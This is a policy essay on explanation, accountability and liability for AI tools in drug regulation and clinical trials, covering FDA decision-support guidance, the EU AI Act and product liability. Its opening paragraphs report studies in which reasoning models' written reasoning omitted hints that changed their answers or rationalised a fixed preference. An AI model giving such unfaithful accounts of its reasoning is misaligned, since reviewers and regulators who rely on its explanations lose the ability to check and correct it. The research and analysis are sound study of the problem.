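In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently affected it, so an honest account should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek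 R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so detail is not evidence that an account is accurate.

Unfaithful reasoning appears to be much rarer when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models argued for "yes" both times, which suggests they were justifying a preference for "yes". The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test detects only one kind of unfaithful reasoning, and these models are now old, so a company would have to test the model it uses.

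An inaccurate account of how a model reached its answer can still be useful as an argument. Bassan and colleagues used ChatGPT to help derive a permitted daily exposure, the amount of a substance a person could take in every day without expected harm. Roughly, a toxicologist multiplies the highest harmless dose in animals by a person's weight and divides by safety factors. With invented figures, a dose of 100 mg per kilogram in rats and a 50 kg person give 5,000 mg. Dividing by 5 for differences between rats and people, and by 10 for differences among people, gives a limit of 100 mg a day. If the rat study was short, a further factor of up to 10 may be needed, which could lower the limit to 10 mg. A toxicologist can see that a draft left out this factor without knowing how the model works internally.

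Checking a model's answer only works if the checker goes back to the evidence. In a factsheet for regulators' staff, the EMA (2024) recommends asking a language model to validate its own answer and cross-checking the answer with other sources. The cross-check is much more useful, because the model's second reply may be another rationalisation.

### What matters most at each level

| Level | Main user during the work | Explanation that matters most |
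|---|---|---|
| Assistive | The person who decides | Sources for each statement, and what the search left out |
| Approval | The person who approves each case | A reason for this case that can be checked against the evidence |
| Supervised | The person who watches | A warning about which cases to look at, with a short reason for each |
| Autonomous | Nobody | Test results before release and complete logs afterwards |

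At the assistive level, the person has to form her own view, so she needs to be able to check the source material. For an FDA reviewer reading an AI summary of liver results, a link to each table and a list of the reports the software could not open are much more useful than an account of how the model chose its words.

Explanations matter most at the approval level, because the approver must accept or reject a particular proposal. They can also do the most harm there, if they persuade the approver without helping her check the proposal. A company should test its explanations on both correct and incorrect proposals, and drop any that make approvers more likely to accept both.

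A supervisor watching hundreds of cases can't read a reason for each. She needs the system to flag the doubtful ones and give a reason for each flag that is short enough to read while she can still intervene. Since the system will be confident about some of its errors, an auditor must also review the records of cases it didn't flag.

With full autonomy, a reason can't prevent a mistake, because nobody reads it before the action takes effect. If the filling line discards whatever the Drug B cameras reject, 10,000 well-written reasons per batch don't protect patients. The company has to protect them with tests that measure how often the cameras are wrong and under what conditions, and with logs it can use to detect when those conditions have changed. Reasons for individual cases are still useful after something goes wrong, but the company can reconstruct one only if it has kept the inputs,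 the output and the model version. Rerunning the case is not enough if the model can give different outputs for the same input.

The draft *Annex 22* for drug factories, published by PIC/S, an international group of manufacturing inspectorates, takes roughly this approach. It expects companies to record which features led to each classification during testing, using methods such as SHAP or heat maps. Staff then review those features before they approve the test results. This could reveal that the cameras had learned to judge a vial by the glare on its label instead of the level of the liquid. Finding that fault once, before release, is more useful than having a heat map for every vial. The draft also suggests that a model might return "undecided" when its confidence is very low, which would show people which vials to check by hand.

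Regulators need the description of the system at every level, since they judge the arrangement as a whole. The affected person's need for an explanation also changes little. Someone sent home from a trial has the same interest in knowing the reason, whether a doctor signed the discharge or software issued it.

### TREAT and the summit's dispute

The TREAT principle, which participants discussed at the 2024 regulators' summit, covers more than explanation. A taskforce on language models with participants from 13 countries proposed it, and the letters stand for:

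- Trustworthiness: whether people have good grounds to rely on the system.
- Reproducibility: whether it gives consistent results.
- Explainability: how much insight people can get into the reasons for its output.
- Applicability: the limits within which its performance is known.
- Transparency: openness about its data, design and decision-making.

Listing trustworthiness among the things that make AI trustworthy is a bit circular, but a regulator can ask about the other four separately.

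Summit participants disagreed most directly about explainability and reached no consensus on it. Some argued that it matters less if a model is consistently reliable, since people who perform reliably rarely have to explain themselves. Hartung and colleagues describe this as the rationale behind TREAT, in which AI should earn trust as people do, through consistent performance. Others replied that a black box (a model whose workings nobody can follow) could be of limited use in regulatory science even within the domain where it had been tested.

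Tong (2026), in slides that give his own views and not the FDA's, asks why anyone should expect more transparency from AI than from other regulated tools. Elsewhere, he compares the accuracy of animal tests with that of DeepDILI, a model that predicts whether a drug will injure the human liver. Its developers trained it on 753 drugs approved before 1997 and tested it on 249 approved later. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, while Tong puts the accuracy of rat studies below 50 per cent. Someone who puts performance before explanation could argue from these figures that, if regulators accept rat studies, which nobody can fully explain either, it would be odd to refuse a better predictor because it is opaque.

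That is a good argument for using DeepDILI as one piece of evidence, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time is wrong about three drugs in ten, and a reviewer can't tell from that average whether hers is one of them. The yes-or-no answer also limits the model's use. *AI snake oil?* (Hartung, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that liver-injury classifiers often ignore dose, so they can't show whether a drug is harmful only above the amount patients would take. The reviewer therefore couldn't set a dosing limit from even a perfectly reliable "yes".

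Each side is right about a different kind of decision. Reliable performance can replace reasons when the output is a final answer to a narrow, repeated question and someone can count the errors, as with vials. A person who has to combine the output with other evidence still needs reasons, because she has to know what the output already takes into account. Most regulatory judgements about a new medicine involve combining evidence in this way. They also come up only once, so nobody can build a record of reliability for that exact question.

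Tong matches the TREAT elements to four categories of AI, which resemble the four levels of human involvement. Assistive AI mainly needs transparency about sources. "Augmentative" AI, which recommends while a person decides, needs a defined domain and scientific explanations. "Autocratic" AI, which makes decisions within preset rules under human oversight, must be reproducible, explainable and transparent. Autonomous AI needs all five elements. The first two steps seem right. But at the top, the scheme requires more of everything without distinguishing explanations meant for testers from explanations of each case. A developer could therefore spend heavily on explaining individual cases when nobody will read the explanations in time.

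### When a checkable basis decides whether software is a device

US law attaches a large consequence to one kind of explanation. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, interprets the four conditions that such software must meet:

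1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

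Two of the guidance's examples show how much the fourth condition matters. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies closest to her patient, and lists warnings from the drugs' labels, so it is not a device. Another program ranks approved depression treatments in much the same way but leaves out those three things, so the FDA would regulate it as a device.

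The FDA recommends giving doctors a plain-language account of the algorithm's method, data and validation results, along with information about the individual patient, including any missing data. It does not require doctors to understand the algorithm's inner workings. Another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, falls short even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, because the doctor can't see which inputs it considers, whether the training data resemble her patients, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The agency is therefore asking for both a description of the system and an explanation of the recommendation for each patient.

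Urgent uses fail the fourth condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can be exempt from regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

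The exemption mostly covers the assistive level, where a doctor chooses from a list. But the FDA now also intends not to enforce device rules when software offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. In one example, the software recommends a specific antibiotic. This is closer to the approval level, because the doctor accepts or rejects one proposal. She also sees no alternatives on the screen that would make her hesitate.

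The main weakness is that the fourth condition concerns what a doctor is able to review, and the experiments suggest that people often accept wrong advice even when they can see the reason for it. A developer can avoid FDA review of its software by supplying an explanation that few doctors use. However, the first condition still keeps X-ray tools like those in the experiments under regulation. The guidance also favours sources and study reports, which are among the more promising aids, and says that some developers may need usability testing. Such a test would be much more informative if it included wrong recommendations and measured how many of them doctors caught.

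### Opaque models and the right to an explanation in Europe

The EMA prefers transparent models but accepts an opaque one if the developer shows that transparent models perform unsatisfactorily or are not robust enough. The developer must then supply the rationale for the model, details of its architecture and training, its test results, and a plan for monitoring it and managing the risks of opacity. In a 2025 presentation on the paper, Westman said that an opaque model needs a stricter test protocol. For high-risk uses, especially opaque models in late-stage trials, that means testing on newly collected data.

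The agency also wants SHAP, LIME or similar methods used whenever possible to explain both the model as a whole and its individual outputs in use. This applies whatever the human role, so a company could have to explain individual outputs that nobody reviews. The EMA's advice on risk plans takes more account of autonomy. It says every model should have a plan that lists likely failures and explains how to suspend the model, and that this is especially important where no human is in the loop.

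Language models fit these expectations poorly. Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the explainability tests in the draft Annex 22 conflict with rationales that a model produces after the fact. The draft avoids this conflict by excluding generative AI from critical uses, but according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the EMA was reassessing that exclusion in mid-2026. If the final text allows these models, it will need a different test, such as whether each statement in the output matches its source.

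For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act separates information for users from explanations for affected people. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. They need to describe features that help explain individual outputs only "where applicable", so an opaque system might come with no such description.

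The Act also requires automatic logs, but protects them less well than technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, and logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. If a harm appears a year after treatment, an investigator could therefore have a full account of how the system was meant to work but no record of what it did. A device maker whose product can cause delayed harm should keep logs for much longer than six months.

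People outside the organisation get less explanation. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that interact with users or generate content, whether or not the systems are high-risk. A patient using a chatbot must be able to learn that it is AI, but Article 50 does not entitle her to an explanation of its advice.

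Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that people make with AI as well as automated ones. But it applies only to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as employment and education, so most medical devices and drug-development tools fall outside it. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* gives one possible exception, a mental health application that reads facial expressions.

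The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may cover some of the rest. When a decision significantly affects someone and is based solely on automated processing, the GDPR gives that person a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reads Article 86 of the AI Act as applying only where this right does not. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy the GDPR, but suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

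If the Drug A trial took place in Europe, a participant whom the model alone sent home would have a fair claim to such an explanation. By the reasoning in *SCHUFA* (2023), she would keep that claim even if a doctor signed whatever the model returned, although a sponsor might argue that the signature means the decision is no longer solely automated. In *SCHUFA*, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

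## Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

If a trial participant has a severe reaction at home after a doctor signed off on the Drug A model's output, people will probably blame the doctor first. She may not deserve the blame, and she may not owe the compensation. When AI contributes to a decision, blame, the duty to compensate and the duty to explain often fall on different people.

Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to justify a decision and bear its consequences. Legal liability is a duty to compensate an injured person or pay a penalty, and the law can impose it even on a company that was not careless. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which usually depends on what a person knew and could have done. A drug maker can therefore owe compensation for a rare defect without deserving blame for it. Similarly, a manager may have to justify to the FDA a decision her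 predecessor made.

Liu and Xu describe a stricter test of moral responsibility, from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person is responsible for an act only if it comes from a process of her own that responds to reasons. A doctor who would sign whatever the screen showed fails this test, because no reason against a discharge would stop her from signing. She may still be to blame for getting into that habit.

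### One wrong rating

Suppose the sponsor builds a version of the Drug A tool on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that other companies adapt. The tool reads each participant's medical record, lists her medicines and test results, and rates her risk. During the trial, the foundation model's developer releases an update that causes the tool to sometimes skip medicines whose names a doctor has abbreviated. One participant takes a medicine that makes the reaction more likely, but the tool misses the medicine and rates her as low-risk. A doctor at the trial hospital signs the discharge, and she has the reaction at home.

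| Party | What it could have known | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | That the update changed how the model reads text, but probably not that a trial depended on it | Warned customers and kept the old version available |
| Trial sponsor | How often the finished tool misses a medicine, before and after the update | Kept the old version until it had tested the new one, or required a second source for the medicines |
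| Trial hospital | That its doctors abbreviate, and how many discharges each of them signs | Tested the tool on its own records and given the doctors more time |
| Doctor who signs | What this participant takes, if she asked | Kept the participant in hospital |

The developer, the doctor and the sponsor each lacked some of the relevant information. The developer knew about the update but not the trial, while the doctor could find out about the medicine but not the update. The sponsor was in the best position to prevent the error because it chose the model, knew how dangerous a wrong rating would be and could test the tool before relying on it. It should bear the most responsibility, even though the doctor was closer to the mistake.

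The hospital's share of responsibility is the least settled. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that many questions remain about who must make sure an AI system's performance doesn't decline over time. She thinks vendors should supply products that keep working and hospitals should vet them, but says vendors don't always do their part. Academic medical centres like hers do a lot of their own checking, but a small trial hospital may not have the staff to do the same.

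*Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 studies and found significant gaps in research on organisational responsibility. About a third of the studies dealt mainly with transparency and explainability, and 16 per cent with responsibility and accountability. The search covered mostly biomedical and technical journals, so it may have missed legal scholarship on the subject.

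### The same error at four levels

At the assistive level, the tool only lists the participant's medicines, and the doctor examines her and decides whether to discharge her. The doctor answers for the discharge. The sponsor answers for the incomplete list, which matters more if the doctor had no other way to learn about the missing medicine.

At the approval level, the tool proposes the discharge, and the doctor is accountable for the case because nothing happens until she signs. The FDA applied the same idea in its warning letter to Purolea, which required an authorised person to clear AI output. But a signature is good evidence of responsibility only if the doctor had the information, time and power to refuse. If she saw only the words "low risk" and had 14 seconds to decide, most of the accountability should fall on whoever set up the review that way.

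At the supervised level, the tool discharges participants while a doctor watches a list of 200 of them. She answers for how she responded to any warning that she saw and had time to act on. If nothing drew a discharge to her attention, she can't justify it. The people who designed the warnings, validated the tool and decided that one doctor could cover 200 participants have to justify it instead.

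At the autonomous level, no doctor follows the case, so the people who designed, validated and authorised the system have to answer for all of it. They have to justify a policy instead of an individual discharge. Whoever authorised a tool that wrongly sent home five participants in every 1,000, as in the earlier example, would have to defend accepting those five errors. Few people would want to sign a statement accepting that error rate for a life-threatening reaction, and that reluctance is a good reason to require a signature.

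### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for the consequences of running it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither can be morally responsible or liable for a machine that learns, because neither can predict its behavior, even in principle. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree, growing as technology becomes more complex and people have less direct control over it.

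The argument is right that the sponsor could not have predicted individual outputs, such as the tool skipping this medicine for this participant. But the sponsor could have measured how often the tool skips medicines, and it chose to use the tool anyway. Similarly, drug makers can't predict which patients a drug will harm, but they are still expected to study how many it will.

Matthias's argument is stronger when a system fails in a way that nobody had thought to test. The sponsor could still have foreseen that another company might change the model, even without knowing what would go wrong. Many regulated models stop learning before anyone uses them, as the draft Annex 22 expects for critical work. This makes them easier to test, though a fixed model can still give an unexpected result for a record unlike any in its tests.

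### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, but this protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which followed ice blocking the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnecting. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

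The two problems can occur together. When nobody clearly answers for a failure, people may blame the human closest to it. This risk is greatest at the approval level, because a person who signs off on a decision appears to have controlled it.

Under **strict liability**, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care, so no one has to prove it was at fault. The EU's new product liability law, *Liability for defective products* (2024), calls liability without fault the "sole means of adequately addressing" how to share the risks of modern technology fairly. This answers Matthias on who should pay, since the manufacturer is liable even if it didn't predict the failure. But it doesn't identify who should have acted differently, and a wealthy company could treat the payments as a cost of doing business.

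**Duties on organisations** cover the conditions in which people work. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that gives the job to an overworked junior doctor has failed in its own duty. Under US rules for drug trials, a sponsor can transfer its duties to a contract research organisation only in writing, and keeps any duty that the document leaves out. The same standard could apply to a sponsor that expects its AI supplier to test each update.

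**A named owner** gives regulators someone to question when nobody signs individual cases. Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines, which covers computerised systems, already distinguishes two such roles. The system owner is responsible for a system's availability, maintenance and data security, while the process owner is responsible for the business process it serves. The process owner is the better person to answer for an AI system's decisions, because software can run without interruption and still release bad batches. But a named owner who can't suspend the system or see its error rates would take the blame for failures they couldn't stop or detect.

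### Regulators who license people

Professional licensing bodies have particular trouble overseeing autonomous systems. *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice* (Gregory and Austin, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people from the bodies that regulate pharmacists in Canada and the US. All 12 said their authority covered people, not machines. They saw a legitimate reason to intervene if a pharmacist could have checked or overridden the AI and did not. If the technology allowed no override, they saw no basis for acting, regardless of the outcome for patients.

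This position could leave pharmacists taking the blame for the AI's mistakes. Gregory and Austin warn that as pharmacists lose skills, they may approve whatever the AI suggests, making their oversight "merely theatrical". When the researchers raised this problem, the regulators still treated the opportunity to override the AI as enough. A pharmacist could therefore be investigated for approving one wrong suggestion among hundreds of correct ones in a day, even if her employer had set an impossible pace.

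Tying oversight to human involvement also rewards the wrong design. A pharmacy chain exposes its pharmacists to discipline if it lets them override the software, and it avoids the regulator's oversight by removing the override. In the Utah programme that lets AI refill prescriptions, a licensing body may have no one to investigate unless a pharmacist can refuse each refill.

The regulators acknowledged the gap but thought governments, courts or standards bodies should fill it, for example through lawsuits against the manufacturer. They preferred guidance to binding rules for AI in general. Some doubted that a licensing body could take on companies as powerful as Google and Microsoft, and some feared that the public would see regulation of AI as overreach. The regulators agreed on seven principles for such guidance, including back-up systems, regular audits and openness with patients. Those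 principles could help a pharmacist choose a tool, but they leave the gap open because guidance isn't binding.

The regulators seem to understate their powers a little. US state pharmacy boards generally license pharmacies as well as pharmacists, and a pharmacy usually has to name a pharmacist in charge. A board could hold that pharmacist or the pharmacy accountable for installing an autonomous system, without claiming to regulate the system itself. The FDA could also act if the software counted as a medical device.

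Gregory and Austin recruited their 12 participants through their own contacts and those participants' suggestions, so the group may be less varied than pharmacy regulators in general. The interviews also concern pharmacy practice rather than drug approval. But the problem would be similar for any body that licenses individual professionals, such as a medical board.

### A confidential file on the foundation model

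Product regulators can hold a device maker responsible for a model that neither of them can examine. In its discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggests a voluntary foundation model master file, through which the model's developer would give the agency information in confidence. A device maker could refer to the file in its own submission with the developer's permission, and FDA reviewers could read it.

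According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known limitations and failure modes, and its results on health-related tests. It could also include commitments about updates and record whether audit logs are available. If the sponsor's tool in the Drug A example had been a device, a commitment about updates might have given the sponsor warning before the tool began to skip medicines.

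The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The file would spread knowledge among the parties involved, but unevenly. FDA reviewers might learn of a weakness that the device maker, which has to answer for the product, never hears about. A summary of known failures for device makers would help, and developers could probably write one without revealing trade secrets.

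Foundation model developers might choose not to submit a voluntary file. The discussion paper mentions their "limited incentive to disclose", according to Innolitics, and asks what would make such a file useful. The FDA already accepts similar files for drug ingredients and components. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, gave MedTech Dive the example of a company that makes gel capsules and doesn't want its customers to know the recipe. A capsule maker needs drug companies to buy its capsules, but medical devices are probably a small part of a foundation model developer's business, so losing those customers would matter less. The consultants at Innolitics are more hopeful and think openness could help a developer compete for device makers' business.

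Device makers have more power if they use contracts. Covington reports that the FDA also asks how contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to changes in someone else's model. Innolitics advises them to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes. A large manufacturer could probably get such terms, but a start-up may have to accept the developer's standard ones.

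### The EU's new product liability rules

Unlike the master file, EU law extends liability along the supply chain whether or not a developer wants to take part. Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. When a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is also liable, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A foundation model inside a medical device could be such a component.

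The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the original text said 10 December but was later corrected. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Two patients injured by similar tools in 2028 could have different rights if one tool went on sale shortly before the starting date and the other shortly after.

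Each member state has to write the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. According to Matheson, Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the government said it would meet the deadline. Where a country is late, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a company and has to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

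A claimant must show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong output may not prove a defect. If a tool misses 10 per cent of dangerous reactions and its maker clearly said so, a court could find that it worked as people were entitled to expect. The claim would be much stronger if an update had raised the miss rate to 20 per cent.

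Several rules favour the claimant in such a case:

- A manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if a software update under its control caused it, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if it refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Matheson notes that the directive gives innovative medical devices as an example.
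- Regulatory approval counts as evidence of safety but does not rule out a defect.

Article 13 adds protection against the moral crumple zone, because a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. If a defective tool rated a patient as low-risk and the patient was harmed as a result, its maker could not pay the patient less because a doctor had signed off on the rating.

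People can also bring claims long after the event. An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage and its cause, but must do so within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear. A company that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could find it very hard to rebut a presumption that its software had failed.

National choices weaken some of this protection. The development risk defence excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence is close to Matthias's argument, and AI companies are likely to use it. Finland plans to continue excluding it, Germany keeps it, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. A company cannot rely on the defence just because it did not find the defect itself, so the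 defence should rarely help one that skipped an obvious test.

Getting evidence from a foundation model developer may also be difficult. Under the German act, a court can order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not party to the case. But they may withhold trade secrets, and their refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A patient who sues only the device maker may therefore still not learn what changed in the underlying model.

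Medicines may fall under different rules because the directive leaves existing national liability schemes for pharmaceuticals in place. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany's draft left certain medicines to its Medicinal Products Act. If AI-written specifications led to a contaminated medicine, the patient would normally base the claim on the medicine itself and would not have to prove that AI was involved.

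The Drug A tool is a harder case because a sponsor that built it for its own trial never sold it, and might argue that it never put a product into service either. EU clinical trial law separately requires countries to have compensation arrangements, such as insurance, for participants injured by a trial. The directive also doesn't cover purely economic losses. If a company's application failed because an agency's AI tool misread it, the company could not use the directive to recover its lost sales, although the agency would still have to justify its decision.

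Product liability doesn't reach the hospital or the doctor unless one of them also made or substantially modified the product. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) says that such claims now depend on national law. A participant who thinks the hospital gave its doctors too many discharges to check would therefore have to prove carelessness under the law of the country where the trial took place.

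## How ethical requirements become part of oversight

A patient can claim compensation only if she knows that something went wrong. If a model is less accurate for people like her, she and her doctor may never find out. Ethical guidance on AI in health is meant to prevent such harms, but it mostly states values, like fairness and respect for autonomy, without specifying how to show that a system meets them.

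The World Health Organization (WHO) published six ethical principles for AI in health in 2021. The Next Web's *The first WHO report on AI in healthcare is a mixed bag* (2021) lists them as autonomy, well-being and safety, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, inclusiveness and equity, and responsiveness and sustainability. According to Alzheimer Europe's *WHO launches global report on AI and health*, the report also calls for impact assessments and for involving patients and the public in the design of AI. In its later guidance on models that handle images as well as text, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, WHO asks governments to set legal standards for these models regardless of their risk or benefit.

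A WHO discussion paper on AI and evidence for health policy recommends "decision gateways" with a human in the loop, according to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*. This is the closest WHO has come to a pass-or-fail check, because an auditor can establish whether a person approved a decision at a gateway. Before an auditor can check most values, someone has to choose what to measure and which result would stop the system. The checks below are suggestions, not legal requirements.

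| Value | Check | Who performs it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair performance | Error rates in each group stay below a limit set in advance | The company, with an independent statistician | Before release, at fixed intervals and after every update |
| Consent and privacy | Each use of a person's data matches a permission or another legal basis | An ethics committee for the consent form, an auditor for the records | Before data enter the model and before any new use |
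| Ability to challenge | Someone with power to reverse a decision answers objections in time | The organisation using the system | Before release, then regularly with test objections |
| A say for those affected | The company can show what patients asked for and how it responded | An ethics committee | Before the company fixes its limits, and whenever it changes them |

### Fair performance across groups

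*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites a chest X-ray model that underdiagnosed Black and Hispanic patients and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Good average performance can easily hide underdiagnosis in particular groups.

The figures in this example are invented. As before, 50 of 1,000 trial participants would have the reaction, and the Drug A model misses five of them. Suppose also that 100 participants share an ancestry that was rare in the training data.

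| | Everyone | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Would have the reaction | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Reactions missed | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe participants kept in hospital | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.8% | 92% |
| Share of reactions missed | 10% | 4.4% | 60% |

Accuracy barely differs between the groups because most participants are safe and the model is usually right about them. A sponsor could report accuracy for each group and still hide the problem. It has to report missed reactions for each group, because they are the most important error here.

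A doctor who signs discharges one at a time probably wouldn't notice either. If ten doctors shared the work equally, each would see about nine low-risk ratings from the small group, and about 97 per cent of them would be right. At most three of the doctors would handle any of the group's three missed reactions, and they could reasonably attribute what they saw to bad luck.

Someone therefore has to compare groups at every level of human involvement, but the comparison changes. At the assistive level, a tool that lists medicines less completely for one group can lead a careful doctor to make worse decisions about patients in that group. At the approval level, the company should measure the errors that remain after review, since doctors may correct more of them for some groups than for others. At the supervised level, it should also check that warnings flag errors equally often in each group.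 At the autonomous level, no doctor follows cases, so the company needs a limit that automatically stops discharges for the affected group until a doctor has examined them.

Small groups make such limits hard to test. Three misses out of five are compatible with a true miss rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. Even if the model had caught all five reactions, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. If the sponsor set a limit of 15 per cent, it would need 19 reactions in that group without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit, which would take about 380 participants. The check therefore needs a third result, "not enough evidence", and a doctor should examine the group's members until the sponsor has more.

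A sponsor can fill the gap better by collecting real data than by using computer-generated participants. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) warns that synthetic data can amplify bias in the original data, with an added risk if the original sample was small. However, collecting real data means recording sensitive details such as ethnicity, and WHO notes that some communities prefer not to take part.

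Fairness also requires more than equal error rates. Nichol and colleagues asked a panel of 14 experts about an autonomous AI tool that screens children with diabetes for eye disease. Children from minority and poorer families were less likely to get the recommended screening and more likely to have the disease. For a child who would otherwise not be examined, a tool slightly worse than a specialist could still be a large improvement. Some panellists feared the tool would entrench "tiers of care", with specialists for well-off patients and only AI for the rest. A company should therefore compare its tool with the care each group gets now, as well as with the best care available.

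### Consent and privacy

The AI company DeepMind received identifiable patient records from the UK's National Health Service without the patients' explicit consent. Both organisations argued that consent was implied, and no ethics committee had approved the project, according to WHO. An auditor could look for similar problems by drawing 50 records at random from a model's training data and asking for the permission or other legal basis that covers each.

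The timing of the check matters because participants can normally leave a study and ask researchers to delete their data, but WHO says deletion is impossible for data supplied to some models, including generative ones. It says researchers may need to tell participants this before they agree to take part. It also suggests telling them about the AI's role, its known error rate, and any outside company that will receive their data or train a model on it.

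Consent has to cover more as humans become less involved in individual cases. A participant whose doctor uses an AI summary can ask the doctor about it later. In the Drug A trial, no doctor considers whether to discharge a participant, so the consent form should explain beforehand that a model alone will determine whether she stays in hospital. It should also state how often the model misses reactions in people like her.

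Software can take over the consent conversation. WHO describes a small, non-randomised study in which the process took 44 minutes with a chatbot and 76 minutes in person, and nearly all participants passed a quiz on what they had read. WHO thinks chatbots may suit low-risk research but worries about vulnerable people, who need more careful engagement. Introducing them first in a trial with a life-threatening side effect seems unwise.

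### Challenging a decision

A right to an explanation, where one exists, helps a person frame an objection but does not make anyone act on it. She also needs to reach someone who can reverse the decision in time to help. In the Drug A trial, a workable rule would be that anyone who objects to going home stays until a doctor has examined her. The hospital could test the rule by having staff pose as participants, report a medicine that the model missed, and record whether a doctor came before discharge.

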